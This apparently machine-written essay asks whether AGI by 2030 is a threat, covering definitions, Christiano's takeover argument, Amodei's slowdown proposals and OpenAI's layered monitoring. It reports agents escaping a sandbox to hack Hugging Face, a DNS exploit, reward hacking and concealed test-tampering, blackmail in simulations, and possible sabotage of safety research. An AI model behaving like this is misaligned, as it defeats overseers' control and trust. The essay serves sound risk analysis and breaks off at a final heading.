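# Whether AGI by 2030 Is a Threat, and What Monitoring AI Progress Would Need to Track

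## What "AGI by 2030" and "a threat" mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that matches or beats humans at most cognitive work. The word "general" distinguishes it from narrow systems such as chess engines, which beat every human at one game but can do nothing else. A small community of researchers formed around the idea in the 1990s, when the field was at a low point. One of them, Ben Goertzel, recalls in Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026) that people considered anyone who talked about building thinking machines "a nutcase". OpenAI and several of its rivals have since declared AGI a goal. Some company heads expect it before 2030, a few say it is already here, and some researchers think it could be catastrophic.

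A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, released or not. An agent is a model that uses tools, such as a web browser or a code editor, to work towards a goal over many steps. A harness is the software that gives a model tools, memory and instructions during a test or task. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare models. A system card is the developer's report of a model's test results and risk assessment at release. Misalignment is a mismatch between what a system pursues and what its developers intended.

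### Definitions of AGI

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically ...". Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* splits this into two conditions, that the system can do many kinds of work and that it does so without a person directing each action. Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, told Information Age that the phrase "economically valuable" contains a hidden value judgement, because wages, regulation and institutions determine which work counts. OpenAI has also described AGI as AI "generally smarter than humans". Johnson objects that nobody can measure this without first settling which humans to compare the AI with, at which tasks, and with which tools.

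Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, defines AGI more strictly, as a system that can do any cognitive task humans can do, not just most of them. Under this definition, one weakness would disqualify a system that is superhuman at everything else. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and skilled forecasters, uses a still stricter definition. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a system better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation.

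The essay *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?* bases its definition on consequences instead. It defines AGI as AI that can take over more than 95% of economic activity from people at a competitive cost, including jobs that do not exist yet. A system that could do a job but cost more than the worker would not count. A system confined to a screen would not count either, because economic activity includes building, nursing and cooking. The essay sets the threshold at 95% because "seriously world-changing impacts" might begin roughly there.

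These definitions differ partly because they mix two qualities that Musser separates, generality and level of ability. A pocket calculator is superhuman at a narrow task, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford considered only generality when they announced in 2023 that AGI had arrived, arguing that language models could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. Other researchers care most about how a system learns. Joscha Bach, another early advocate of AGI, thinks a truly intelligent machine should not need to read the entire internet first.

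A forecast of AGI therefore means little without a definition. Inc. Russia reported that in November 2026 Shane Legg of Google DeepMind raised his probability of AGI by 2028 from 50% to 65%. That figure would be astonishingly high under the 95% definition and far too low under Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's. There is some reason to single out 2030. *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, from the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, argues that spending on computing power and research cannot keep growing at current rates much beyond that date, so either AI will reach something like AGI by then or progress will slow markedly.

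### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released its frontier model GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Axios's *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that the company's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI and left users to judge for themselves. When reporters asked whether this was a formal declaration, he called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (Siegler, 2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*). In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch, he guessed that one of three models would cross most people's threshold for AGI: the previous model, Astra or the next one. Business Standard notes that OpenAI's launch materials made no formal claim to AGI.

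Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote without qualification on 6 September that "AGI has arrived." He gave no definition, and The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) points out that Nvidia had sold the chips that trained Astra and had invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February. Huang had made a similar announcement earlier in the year, which TechSpot (2026) says was based on the popularity of AI agents. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* quotes that reply but criticizes Marcus as well, arguing that critics keep changing the criteria for AGI and that several of the ten tasks Marcus now wants an AGI to perform look more like superintelligence. This criticism has some merit, since a test that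 hardly any human could pass is an odd way to measure human-level ability.

Much of the argument was about one benchmark, ARC-AGI-3, in which an agent must work out the rules and goal of unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions. ARC Prize, which makes the benchmark, reported two results in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The same Astra model scored 62.7% in a standard harness, where it carries forward only the notes it chooses to write, and 99.9% in a harness that also preserves its hidden reasoning between moves. ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the benchmark in the standard harness, and it declined to call Astra AGI.

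ARC Prize's definition of AGI helps explain its reasons. Under that definition, an AGI can "acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can". Astra did very well on efficiency, needing fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels in the more generous harness. Whether it can acquire "any skill" remains open, since the games have fixed rules and closed-ended goals and the world outside them does not. ARC Prize had also said when it launched the benchmark that a perfect score would not prove AGI, so its refusal was consistent with its earlier position.

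The AGI Society, a group of AGI researchers, published the broadest comparison, *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). It starts from the position that no generally accepted empirical test for AGI exists, then compares Astra with proposed tests going back to Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a machine must pass for a human in conversation. For that test and the Lovelace Test, in which a machine must originate something its designers cannot explain, it lists evidence only from earlier GPT models. Nobody had evaluated Astra directly on several other proposed dimensions. The comparison includes the ten tasks Marcus drew up with the policy researcher Miles Brundage, which require success on at least eight. It also warns against pooling the achievements of different models. OpenAI had just disclosed a proposed proof of a famous problem in fluid mathematics, but a stronger internal model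 had produced it, and Astra was used afterwards to formalise and check the argument.

Whether Astra meets OpenAI's own charter is surprisingly hard to tell. The company published good results on operating a computer and weaker ones on automating whole workflows, yet TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* observes that one of its own benchmarks of economic work was missing from the launch. On the public evidence, the verdict changes from one definition to the next:

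| Definition | Does Astra meet it? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended ability through language (Agüera y Arcas and Norvig) | Yes | So did the language models of 2023 |
| Outperforms humans at most economically valuable work (OpenAI) | Disputed | Strong computer use, but thin evidence on whole jobs |
| Learns any skill as efficiently as a human (ARC Prize) | Not shown | Efficient in closed games; the benchmark covers nothing more open-ended |
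| Any cognitive task humans can do (Hassabis) | Very unlikely | Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales expects it to fail at things an eight-year-old can do |
| Beats a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation (Forecasting Research Institute) | Not shown | No published test covers every such occupation |
| Can replace humans at more than 95% of economic activity | No | Too much of the economy is physical work |

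Newer models have not ended the argument. One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* limits AGI to intellectual tasks done on a computer and requires a model to match most human experts at most of them. It still judges Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 to be only "almost" AGI, because the model falls well behind people in parts of many tasks. Information Age reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term" but also said it was "sort of" here.

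### Four kinds of threat

"Threat" is also imprecise. People who worry about advanced AI use the word for at least four different dangers, and a remedy for one may do nothing about another.

Misuse is the most familiar kind of threat. A person or group with harmful aims uses an AI system to do something they lack the skills for, such as breaking into computer networks or building a weapon. Making the system more obedient to its user does not help, because it is already doing what the user wants. The defences are to have the system refuse harmful requests, limit access to it and monitor its users.

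In a loss of human control, the AI system itself acts against the wishes of the people responsible for it, usually because it is misaligned. Harm can occur even if no person intends it. In July 2026 OpenAI agents escaped a testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The extreme case is AI takeover, in which AI systems pursuing their own goals hold decisive power and humans cannot stop them. 80,000 Hours imagines one way this could happen, in which millions of agents, better coordinated than today's and with access to robots, attack and take control of infrastructure and the economy.

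AI could also advance faster than institutions can respond, even if every system works as intended and no user is malicious. Legislatures, courts and safety testers work over months and years. 80,000 Hours suggests that if AI systems take over enough of AI research, three to five years of progress could happen in less than one. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, raised a related worry in an essay on the same day as Huang's post. According to The Next Web's summary, he argues that no company has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer.

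The last danger is concentration of power, which arises when a few people own the technology and it works as they intend. Rulers and employers have always needed the cooperation of soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse, but AI that does these people's jobs removes that check.

Measures against misuse can make concentration worse. OpenAI has restricted Astra's most dangerous hacking abilities to a small group of vetted users, which keeps them from criminals but also concentrates access. Brockman told Stratechery that such capabilities should not stay confined to a few companies forever, and he wants defenders to have them before attackers do.

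### Three claims in one sentence

"AGI by 2030 is a threat" joins three claims. A system that meets some stated definition will arrive by 2030. Such a system could do enormous harm if nobody takes adequate precautions. And those precautions will not be in place in time. The probability of the whole is a product:

P(threat) = P(arrival) × P(danger, given arrival) × P(unprepared, given both)

Someone who assigns these probabilities of 60%, 50% and 50% gets a combined probability of 15%, despite considering each step at least as likely as not. The conditions matter because the claims are not independent. An earlier arrival leaves less time to prepare.

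A person can reject any one of the three and keep the others. On AGI's arrival, *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?* describes a slow scenario in which AI is as embedded in daily life by 2035 as the smartphone is today, but the order of things hasn't changed drastically and there is still time to steer. On danger, Brockman told Stratechery that OpenAI is building its systems so that people can control them.

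His case on cybersecurity amounts to denying the third claim. He accepts that the capability is dangerous but argues that defenders have a window to prepare. He said OpenAI had moved a quarter of its production engineers to securing its own systems. His interviewer asked why the company had not done so before its agents broke into Hugging Face. Brockman answered that earlier models would have found much less. That is plausible, but it also means that serious preparation began after the incident. 80,000 Hours thinks society as a whole is not ready.

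The product above covers only harm that comes with AGI, and some harm may well come sooner. A cyberattack requires skill in only one field, so a model could carry one out while failing every strict definition in the table. The Hugging Face break-in happened before Astra's release. Business Standard reports that Astra is the first model to cross the "Critical" threshold in OpenAI's safety framework, meaning that it can find unknown vulnerabilities and build working attacks on well-defended systems largely by itself. Conversely, if Agüera y Arcas and Norvig are right, the world has had AGI since at least 2023 without a catastrophe.

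So evidence against AGI is not always evidence of safety. El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* reports that when Musk declared in November 2026 that superintelligence had arrived, the AI researcher Yann LeCun replied that no car can yet drive itself in all conditions. That is a fair answer to Musk, but a model does not need to be able to drive to break into a company's servers.

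## The view that AGI is close and could take control from humans

In November 2026 the AI researcher Paul Christiano argued in the Hinton Lectures, three public talks in Toronto, that AI systems may soon be able to take power from humans and may try to. Christiano co-invented reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a training technique that made modern chatbots possible. Until this year he was head of safety at the US government's main AI agency, and he now runs the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. In September he joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, which controls OpenAI, and the committee that can halt OpenAI's model releases. He gave the lectures in a personal capacity.

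He opened by saying that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". He defines a takeover as a situation in which AI systems pursuing their own goals "call the shots" on Earth, as humans do now. Even the US president would be as helpless against them as one person trying to stop the US military. A takeover would not have to kill anyone, but he thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die, either during the transition or soon afterwards if humans could not keep their environment habitable.

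Christiano declined to attach a number to "high risk". He said any figure would be a subjective opinion, because no quantitative model produces one and there is no reference class, or set of similar past events, from which to calculate a frequency. In his opinion, if developers built AI as quickly and easily as they could, the odds of a takeover would be "something like a coin flip". He hopes the real probability is much lower because he does not expect them to take the fastest path. But he thinks the risk stays "exceptionally high" even with realistic policy responses, and that some of it falls within the next six to twelve months.

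Christiano (2026), in *personal statement on joining the openai board*, put the risk of catastrophic loss of control at 4% over one year and 15% over three, all things considered. Two months later he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the risk over the next year was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", and significantly higher if developers took no precautions that slowed them down. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, also quotes him giving about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence (AI much better than humans at almost everything) within a year on the current trajectory. If superintelligence had a 50% chance of leading to catastrophic loss of control, that would imply a risk of about 17%, which is roughly consistent with what he told Patel.

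Futurism's *Ex-OpenAI Safety Researcher Says There's a 20% Chance of AI Apocalypse* reported in 2023 that Paul Christiano already gave a 50/50 chance of doom shortly after AI reached human level. His timelines have changed much more than that estimate. In *Paul Christiano*, an earlier interview, Patel called them "relatively modest", with a 15% chance by 2030 and 40% by 2040.

### The argument step by step

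The case in the lectures can be set out as six premises:

1. AI systems will soon automate AI research, and progress will accelerate sharply.
2. Current training produces systems that want high scores and sometimes cheat to get them.
3. Penalising the cheating can teach systems to hide it better.
4. A capable enough system of this kind will come to treat human control as an obstacle.
5. Huge numbers of fast agents would have advantages over humans in hacking, persuasion and weapons.
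6. People may be unable to switch the systems off.

The short timeline depends on the first premise. Human researchers currently limit how fast AI improves. If AI systems did their work, each improvement in training methods would yield more and better automated researchers, which would find the next improvement sooner. But discoveries get harder to make and experiments need scarce computing power, both of which would slow this loop. Christiano's *personal statement on joining the openai board* calls the evidence "very uncertain" but suggests that the loop might be strong enough to overcome both limits. Six months of full automation could then bring more algorithmic progress than the field has made in the nearly ten years since the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. Christiano cites an OpenAI prediction that it might be able to fully automate AI research within 18 months.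 His own range is several months to several years.

In the second lecture, the OpenAI Foundation board member cited a Center for AI Safety benchmark of real freelance jobs that take about ten hours each. Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) reports him saying that AI systems now complete around 40% of these jobs acceptably, up from less than 2% a year ago. He also argued that AI achieved more in mathematics during October than the field had in the previous decade, and asked what would happen if machine learning went the same way. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) notes that he qualified the comparison, calling machine learning "messier" and more constrained by computing power. This difference matters quite a lot because a computer can check a formal proof with little computation,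 while finding out whether a training method works at full scale may take a very expensive experiment. Still, Infobae reports that he raised his probability of sustained acceleration from a half to about two-thirds in two months, based on what he called low-confidence data. One reason was a review of Anthropic's private data by METR, an independent evaluator. He reads the review as consistent with a rough doubling of the pace of AI progress.

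The second premise concerns reinforcement learning, in which developers give an agent a task, a grader scores the result, and training makes the behaviour that scored well more likely. The score is only a stand-in for what the developers want. An agent that changes the test to make broken code pass earns the same score as one that fixes the code. Saying that a system "wants" high scores is shorthand for the tendency this training produces, not a claim about feelings.

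thezvi's *OpenAI Model Hacks Into HuggingFace During Cybersecurity Evaluation* cites figures on such cheating from the UK's AI Security Institute, a government testing body. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview attempted to cheat on 7.8% of the institute's tasks, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 12.6%. In at least half of its attempts, Sol had noticed the constraint and violated it anyway, so misunderstanding is a poor explanation for those cases.

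The third premise follows from the same mechanism. The grader penalizes only the cheating it detects, so undetected cheating still earns full marks. Training may therefore strengthen either honesty or concealment, depending on which the system learns more easily. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of superintelligence, told Persuasion that users had reported a model that changed the tests for its code, admitted the mistake when they objected, then did it again and hid the change. This happened in conversation, not in training, so it supports the premise only indirectly. Christiano claims only that penalties sometimes backfire by strengthening concealment.

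He thinks no available fix is reliable yet. Antena 3's *Avertismentul unui membru din conducerea OpenAI* lists two that he considers unproven: having weaker models supervise stronger ones, and monitoring the reasoning that models write out before they answer. He also doubts his own work. In BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI's "dangerous moment"*, he said that RLHF "will probably break down at some point" and put his nonprofit's chance of finding an alternative closer to 10% than 50%.

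The fifth premise is that AI systems would have the means to take control. BetaKit reports him saying that, if progress since 2018 is any guide, the world could have billions of AI systems within four years that outperform the best humans at everything and think far faster. They could attack computer networks, manipulate people, design new weapons and commandeer robots. Agents have already carried out serious cyberattacks, and Cotra (2026), in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, found that about 700 supposedly isolated agents had worked together on the July attack on Hugging Face. The claims about manipulation, weapons and robots are mostly extrapolation.

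According to BetaKit, Christiano argues that switching the machines off, the usual answer to these concerns, would be difficult partly for political reasons. Enough people would have to agree to a shutdown while rival companies and countries were still gaining from the same systems, and the AI itself could disrupt their efforts to agree. He also raised the risk of theft, telling Patel that if a company built very powerful AI and held it back for safety reasons, there was a good chance that the system, or the techniques for building it, would leak. A shutdown at one company would then leave copies running elsewhere. The argument that a shutdown would be difficult is much more convincing for systems in wide use than for a model still being tested.

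### From cheating to seeking power

The argument depends most on the fourth premise, because it alone gives AI systems a reason to turn against people. The first, fifth and sixth concern what they could do if they did, and evaluators have measured the cheating described in the second. The fourth also has the least direct evidence. According to an unsigned summary at the top of the published lectures, Christiano thinks the Hugging Face attack followed almost the same course as a takeover attempt would, except mainly that the agents did not see humans as obstacles to overcome and had no ambition to take over completely. The nearest thing to such behaviour comes from simulations. TVW, a public-affairs broadcaster, mentions reports of models that tried to blackmail fictional supervisors to avoid being shut down.

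Sceptics can reasonably object that cheating on a task doesn't imply a desire for power. An agent that cheats for a good mark has a limited goal, which may end with the task. The circumstances of the July attack also made hacking an obvious idea. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* concedes that the agents were taking a cybersecurity test, that OpenAI had turned off some of their usual guardrails, and that it may have set up the testing environment badly. On this reading, the agents were overzealous in doing what OpenAI had set them to do, and had too few restraints. Gary Marcus, who accepts that AI could worsen cyberattacks and biological weapons, sees no credible near-term scenario for human extinction, according to Antena 3.

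Christiano replies that takeover needs no new motive. An agent's score depends on a grader, which runs on computers that people control. When the honest route is too hard, an agent can gain by seizing the grader. The July agents ended up in control of the computer cluster that ran their own evaluation. Anyone who would restore the grader then threatens the agent's score. Freedom Bunker's *That’s Terrifying* (2026) quotes him saying that "future agents may end up treating humans as another obstacle" and then look for ways to overcome it. He told BetaKit that the harm has been small so far but might become irreversible with very powerful systems trained on a broader range of tasks.

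Astral Codex Ten adds that broader training might matter because training for success could instil goals at several levels: to complete the task at hand, to repeat the kinds of action that worked before, and to gain capabilities that make success more likely in general. The last goal is close to a desire for power. If computing resources and access to other machines helped an agent on thousands of different tasks, it might learn to acquire them whatever its next task was.

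This reply explains how a system could come to seek power but doesn't establish that one will. thezvi, who finds the argument sound, lists several ways the process could stop before a takeover. The AI might stop seeking more control once it got its reward, or decide that continuing was too risky, or people might notice while they could still reverse the damage. He suspects that many people don't believe such an incident could escalate beyond recovery.

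The risk that a cheating agent would try to take control from people depends largely on how far ahead its goals extend. An agent that cares only about its present score has nothing more to gain once it controls the grader, but one that also cares about later scores has a reason to keep people from taking the grader back, and perhaps to hide what it has done. The published cheating rates do not distinguish the two, because both kinds of agent would cheat on the current task. Evidence that agents gather access or resources they do not need for the current task would support Christiano's view much more strongly.

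The argument predates the incidents. In March 2022, Joe Carlsmith, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, gave a talk on the basic case for worrying about power-seeking AI. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic and takes the risks seriously himself, complains in *The Adolescence of Technology* that some of the loudest voices of 2023 and 2024 called for extreme actions "without having the evidence that would justify them". The events of 2026 partly address his complaint, since they support the second premise well, but they support the fourth much less.

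### The AI 2027 scenario

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025) is the best-known attempt to turn this argument into a story with dates. Daniel Kokotajlo is a former OpenAI researcher, and Scott Alexander writes the blog Astral Codex Ten. Their scenario follows a fictional company called OpenBrain, which is three to nine months ahead of its rivals. It begins in mid-2025 with AI agents that impress in demonstrations but bungle ordinary errands, while specialised coding agents start to change how programmers work. OpenBrain then builds the largest data centres in the world and trains Agent-1 with 4 × 10^27 arithmetic operations, 200 times the scenario's figure for GPT-4.

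OpenBrain then uses each generation of agents to help build the next. During 2027, its researchers find signs that Agent-4, which is far better than they are at AI research, is working against them. The story has two endings. In the "race" ending, the company continues for fear of losing its lead to China, and AI systems eventually kill nearly everyone. In the "slowdown" ending, it slows down and builds systems it can oversee, and humans survive, although a very small group holds enormous power.

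The title of AI 2027 has caused some confusion about what its authors predicted. They expected superhuman AI to have a greater impact over the next decade than the Industrial Revolution, and they wrote the scenario as their best guess at how that might look. They describe it as one of many possible futures, not a recommendation. Their modal year for AGI, the single most likely year, was 2027, but their medians were somewhat later, so they did not predict that AGI would probably arrive by the end of 2027. If a forecaster gives 2027 a 20% chance and spreads the other 80% thinly over the following decades, 2027 is the most likely year even though AGI will probably come after it.

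Kokotajlo and colleagues based their scenario partly on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which participants act out a crisis, and on comments from more than 100 people. This helps make the story coherent, but a long chain of specific events is still very unlikely to happen exactly as written, so the scenario is more useful as a test of whether its premises fit together than as a forecast. The group also points to a forecast that one member wrote in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, which foresaw $100 million training runs and sweeping controls on chip exports.

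*AI #194*, by thezvi, reports that Kokotajlo's baseline now puts the rapid acceleration in 2027. The post also argues that forecasters have recently shortened their timelines too much, and advises readers to prepare for the possibility that things still look mostly normal in 2029.

### Stronger claims and expert estimates

MIRI goes further than Christiano. Its researcher Aaron Scher told TVW that if humanity builds superintelligence with current methods and current understanding, "it would go catastrophically wrong". His claim does not include a date for superintelligence. In his interview with Persuasion, Soares gives the reason that developers grow these systems rather than design them, so the result is more like "a strange alien organism" than an ordinary computer program. A programmer can usually find the line that causes a fault, but developers cannot yet trace a goal that training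 has instilled in the same way.

Christiano and MIRI disagree less than their overall probabilities suggest. In his *personal statement on joining the openai board*, Christiano writes that if people build superintelligence "without more robust alignment", he expects them to lose control of it permanently, which is nearly MIRI's position. His overall probability of losing control is lower because superintelligence may take longer to arrive, and better methods or a deliberate slowdown may come first.

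Surveys suggest that many AI researchers take the danger seriously but think it unlikely. Scher told TVW that the median view among researchers surveyed by AI Impacts, a research group, is "something like a 10% chance" that AI kills everyone if development continues. He was paraphrasing and did not give a time period or the wording of the question, so the figure is not directly comparable with Christiano's 15% for loss of control within three years. Christiano's estimate would also include a takeover that left people alive.

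Individual estimates fall in a similar range. Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton has put the risk that AI escapes human control and wipes out humanity at 10% to 20%, according to Freedom Bunker. Antena 3 reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety-testing team at Anthropic, puts the probability that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%. Nvidia's Jensen Huang dismissed Hinton's 10% as "not grounded on science". Huang is right that nobody has derived these numbers from data, as Christiano admits, but the same lack of data would undermine a confident estimate of zero.

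According to TVW, Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has argued that fears of an unstoppable AI takeover are overblown and that the biggest danger is "capture and centralized control of AI". His reason is that AI will come to mediate the information people receive.

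## The view that AGI is close and its risks can be managed

Many people who build frontier models accept much of Christiano's argument but think careful developers can keep the risk small. Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who has argued this at greatest length, rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, 2026). He argues that whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon depends on the safeguards its developers install and how they test them. Whether people lose control of it depends on how carefully developers train it, how well they can see what it is doing inside, and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong. He writes that the risks will never be zero, but "with the right choices, we can make them very small."

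Amodei accepts that very powerful AI is coming and could do enormous harm, but he thinks precautions can still come in time. He thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and that AI systems may soon be able to build their successors without human help.

### Amodei's case for a slower pace

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September 2026, called on the industry to improve its models more slowly. He gave two reasons for changing his mind. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build the next generation. The second was the Hugging Face attack. He thinks an equally misaligned but more capable swarm of agents could have done catastrophic damage. He worries that within six to twelve months such a swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked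 computers. This forecast is his own judgement, not the result of a calculation he presents.

Amodei thinks calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. Models were then too weak to deceive or cheat in any significant way, so studying their alignment was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models do misbehave in ways researchers can study, and Amodei believes this research could greatly reduce the risk if a slowdown gave researchers "even an extra year or two" before models reached critical levels of capability. According to Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace*, he would use the time to run operations more carefully and to work on alignment, testing, and interpretability (the study of a model's internal workings). OpenAI was more open to a slowdown in 2023, when its *Governance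 of superintelligence* suggested that the world might agree to cap the yearly growth in AI capability.

His plan had three steps. Each frontier company would let outside evaluators work inside it, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to letting evaluators in. Evaluators matter to the other two steps because an agreement to limit progress is of little use if nobody can check compliance.

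The second essay, on 30 November, turned to law. Amodei proposed five elements as the minimum for legislation, which Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, and Gupta, in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model*, set out:

1. Risk assessment. Companies would assess the risks whenever they start training a new frontier model or deploy one internally, and would have to disclose serious incidents.
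2. Testing and auditing. Government agencies, or outside bodies they license, would test models for dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The government could block a release, and could also block training or internal use.
3. Embedded evaluators. Every frontier company would have to give them "roughly employee-like access".
4. A speed limit on recursive self-improvement, the loop in which AI systems build more capable successors that then do the same. A company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones.
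5. Pacing the frontier. The law would restrain the rate of progress across the industry by barring companies from training or deploying more capable systems until they met matching safety standards.

All five elements would apply inside the company before it releases anything. That is sensible, since the models that attacked Hugging Face were in internal testing, and rules that apply only at release would not have covered them. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, who compared the attack to an airplane on a test flight falling on people who were not passengers.

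The waiting period is the most concrete of the five elements, and Amodei compares it to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version, much shorter than the one he wants in law (The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*). The waiting period would probably delay AI progress by less than his argument requires. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested the proposal in the latest model of AI progress from the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's group. In that model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37. The effect is small because researchers keep working with the best AI already in use, which is only slightly worse than the one they are waiting for. These figures depend on the model's accuracy, and the other four elements might add further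 delay. Still, 126 days is about a third of the shortest slowdown that Amodei said would make a large difference.

### OpenAI's four layers

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) gives a more operational version of the same view. It describes "defense in depth", in which several protections overlap so that if one fails, another can prevent the harm, limit it or raise an alarm. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) explains the four layers. Alignment work tries to make the model behave as its developers intend. Security and sandboxing restrict the files, tools and networks it can reach. Blocking safeguards, including automatic classifiers, check users' requests and the model's actions and stop dangerous ones. Monitoring and response look for strange behaviour so that people can investigate and step in.

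OpenAI relies on different layers as a model moves towards the public, and a model must pass a safety review before each move:

| Stage | Who uses the model | What OpenAI mainly relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Researchers, in isolated environments | Sandboxing and monitoring |
| Internal deployment | Employees, for ordinary work | Alignment, classifiers and monitoring |
| External deployment | The public and other organisations | Alignment, classifiers and investigation after the fact |

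During training, OpenAI cannot yet count on a model's alignment, so it cuts the model off from the internet. At the internal stage, the model can reach the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code, because it would not be much use as an employee's assistant without such access. OpenAI acknowledges that this changes the danger considerably. Safety then depends heavily on whether the earlier alignment tests were right.

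The layers partly worked in an incident on 20 September. An agent in training exploited a fault in the system that translates internet names into addresses, and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The sandbox had failed, but monitoring caught the behaviour within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. OpenAI stopped the work two and a half hours after the review began. It now has a central control that can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order, though someone must still decide to give the order.

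The protection that four layers provide depends on whether they fail for the same reasons. If each layer missed one dangerous act in ten and the failures were independent, only one act in 10,000 would get past all four. But a model that is good at finding holes in a sandbox may also be good at finding what the monitor overlooks, in which case far more could get through. OpenAI partly tests for this by having teams of its strongest models try to break out of the sandbox or contact agents they should not be able to reach. Those tests are informative about models as capable as the attackers, but less so about the next generation.

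### Whether safeguards can keep up

Some evidence suggests that protections can improve along with the models. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* describes attempts to extract a model's hidden reasoning, which a rival or criminal could use to train a copy without safeguards. In the company's internal test, automated attackers succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2% of the time against its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, with updated ones. However, OpenAI designed both the defence and the test. The test also concerned attacks by outsiders, so the result supports optimism about misuse more than about loss of control.

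AI systems could also do some of the safety work themselves. *The Checklist*, a 2024 essay on what success at AI safety would require, has a chapter called "Making the AI Systems Do Our Homework". It describes a period when models are transforming the world but are not yet dramatically superhuman in most fields, so people can still loosely follow what they do. Amodei likewise expects AI to be among the best tools for defending against AI that others build carelessly or use maliciously. In a modest example of what time and effort can achieve, Anthropic said delaying its next model had helped it find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems.

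However, the AI helping with safety research may itself have the flaw that researchers are trying to fix. Transformer points out that a sufficiently capable model could sabotage the research subtly, by adjusting some numbers, burying an inconvenient result or steering researchers towards a dead end. Using AI for this work is safest when people can check its results, which is also when they need its help least.

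OpenAI's own leaders doubt that today's methods will last. Monitoring currently depends heavily on the reasoning that models write out as they work. According to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*, Brockman said this kind of monitoring may become less effective as advanced models do more of their computation without writing it down. If so, the monitoring that caught the September incident would weaken as models improved.

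Partly for this reason, Altman and Brockman called for more than safeguards in an essay on 30 November. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports their argument that even a perfectly aligned system could slip beyond human control if it were intelligent enough. They want limits on how far superintelligence may exceed people, which could loosen as safety methods improve, and they want developers to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each capability threshold. This is a notable concession because OpenAI's published account of risk relies more on alignment as a model gains access to the world.

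The blogger Zvi thinks Amodei asserts that AI can be built safely but doesn't argue for it. Zvi agrees that safeguards in practice solve most of the problems with today's systems, except for the economic and social effects, but he sees no reason to assume that competent operations and moderate caution will be enough for superintelligence. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. Zvi replies that Amodei has not explained how the company would find out. I would give this objection the most weight, if only because nearly all the evidence that the risks can be managed comes from models that people can still supervise.

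### The race to the top

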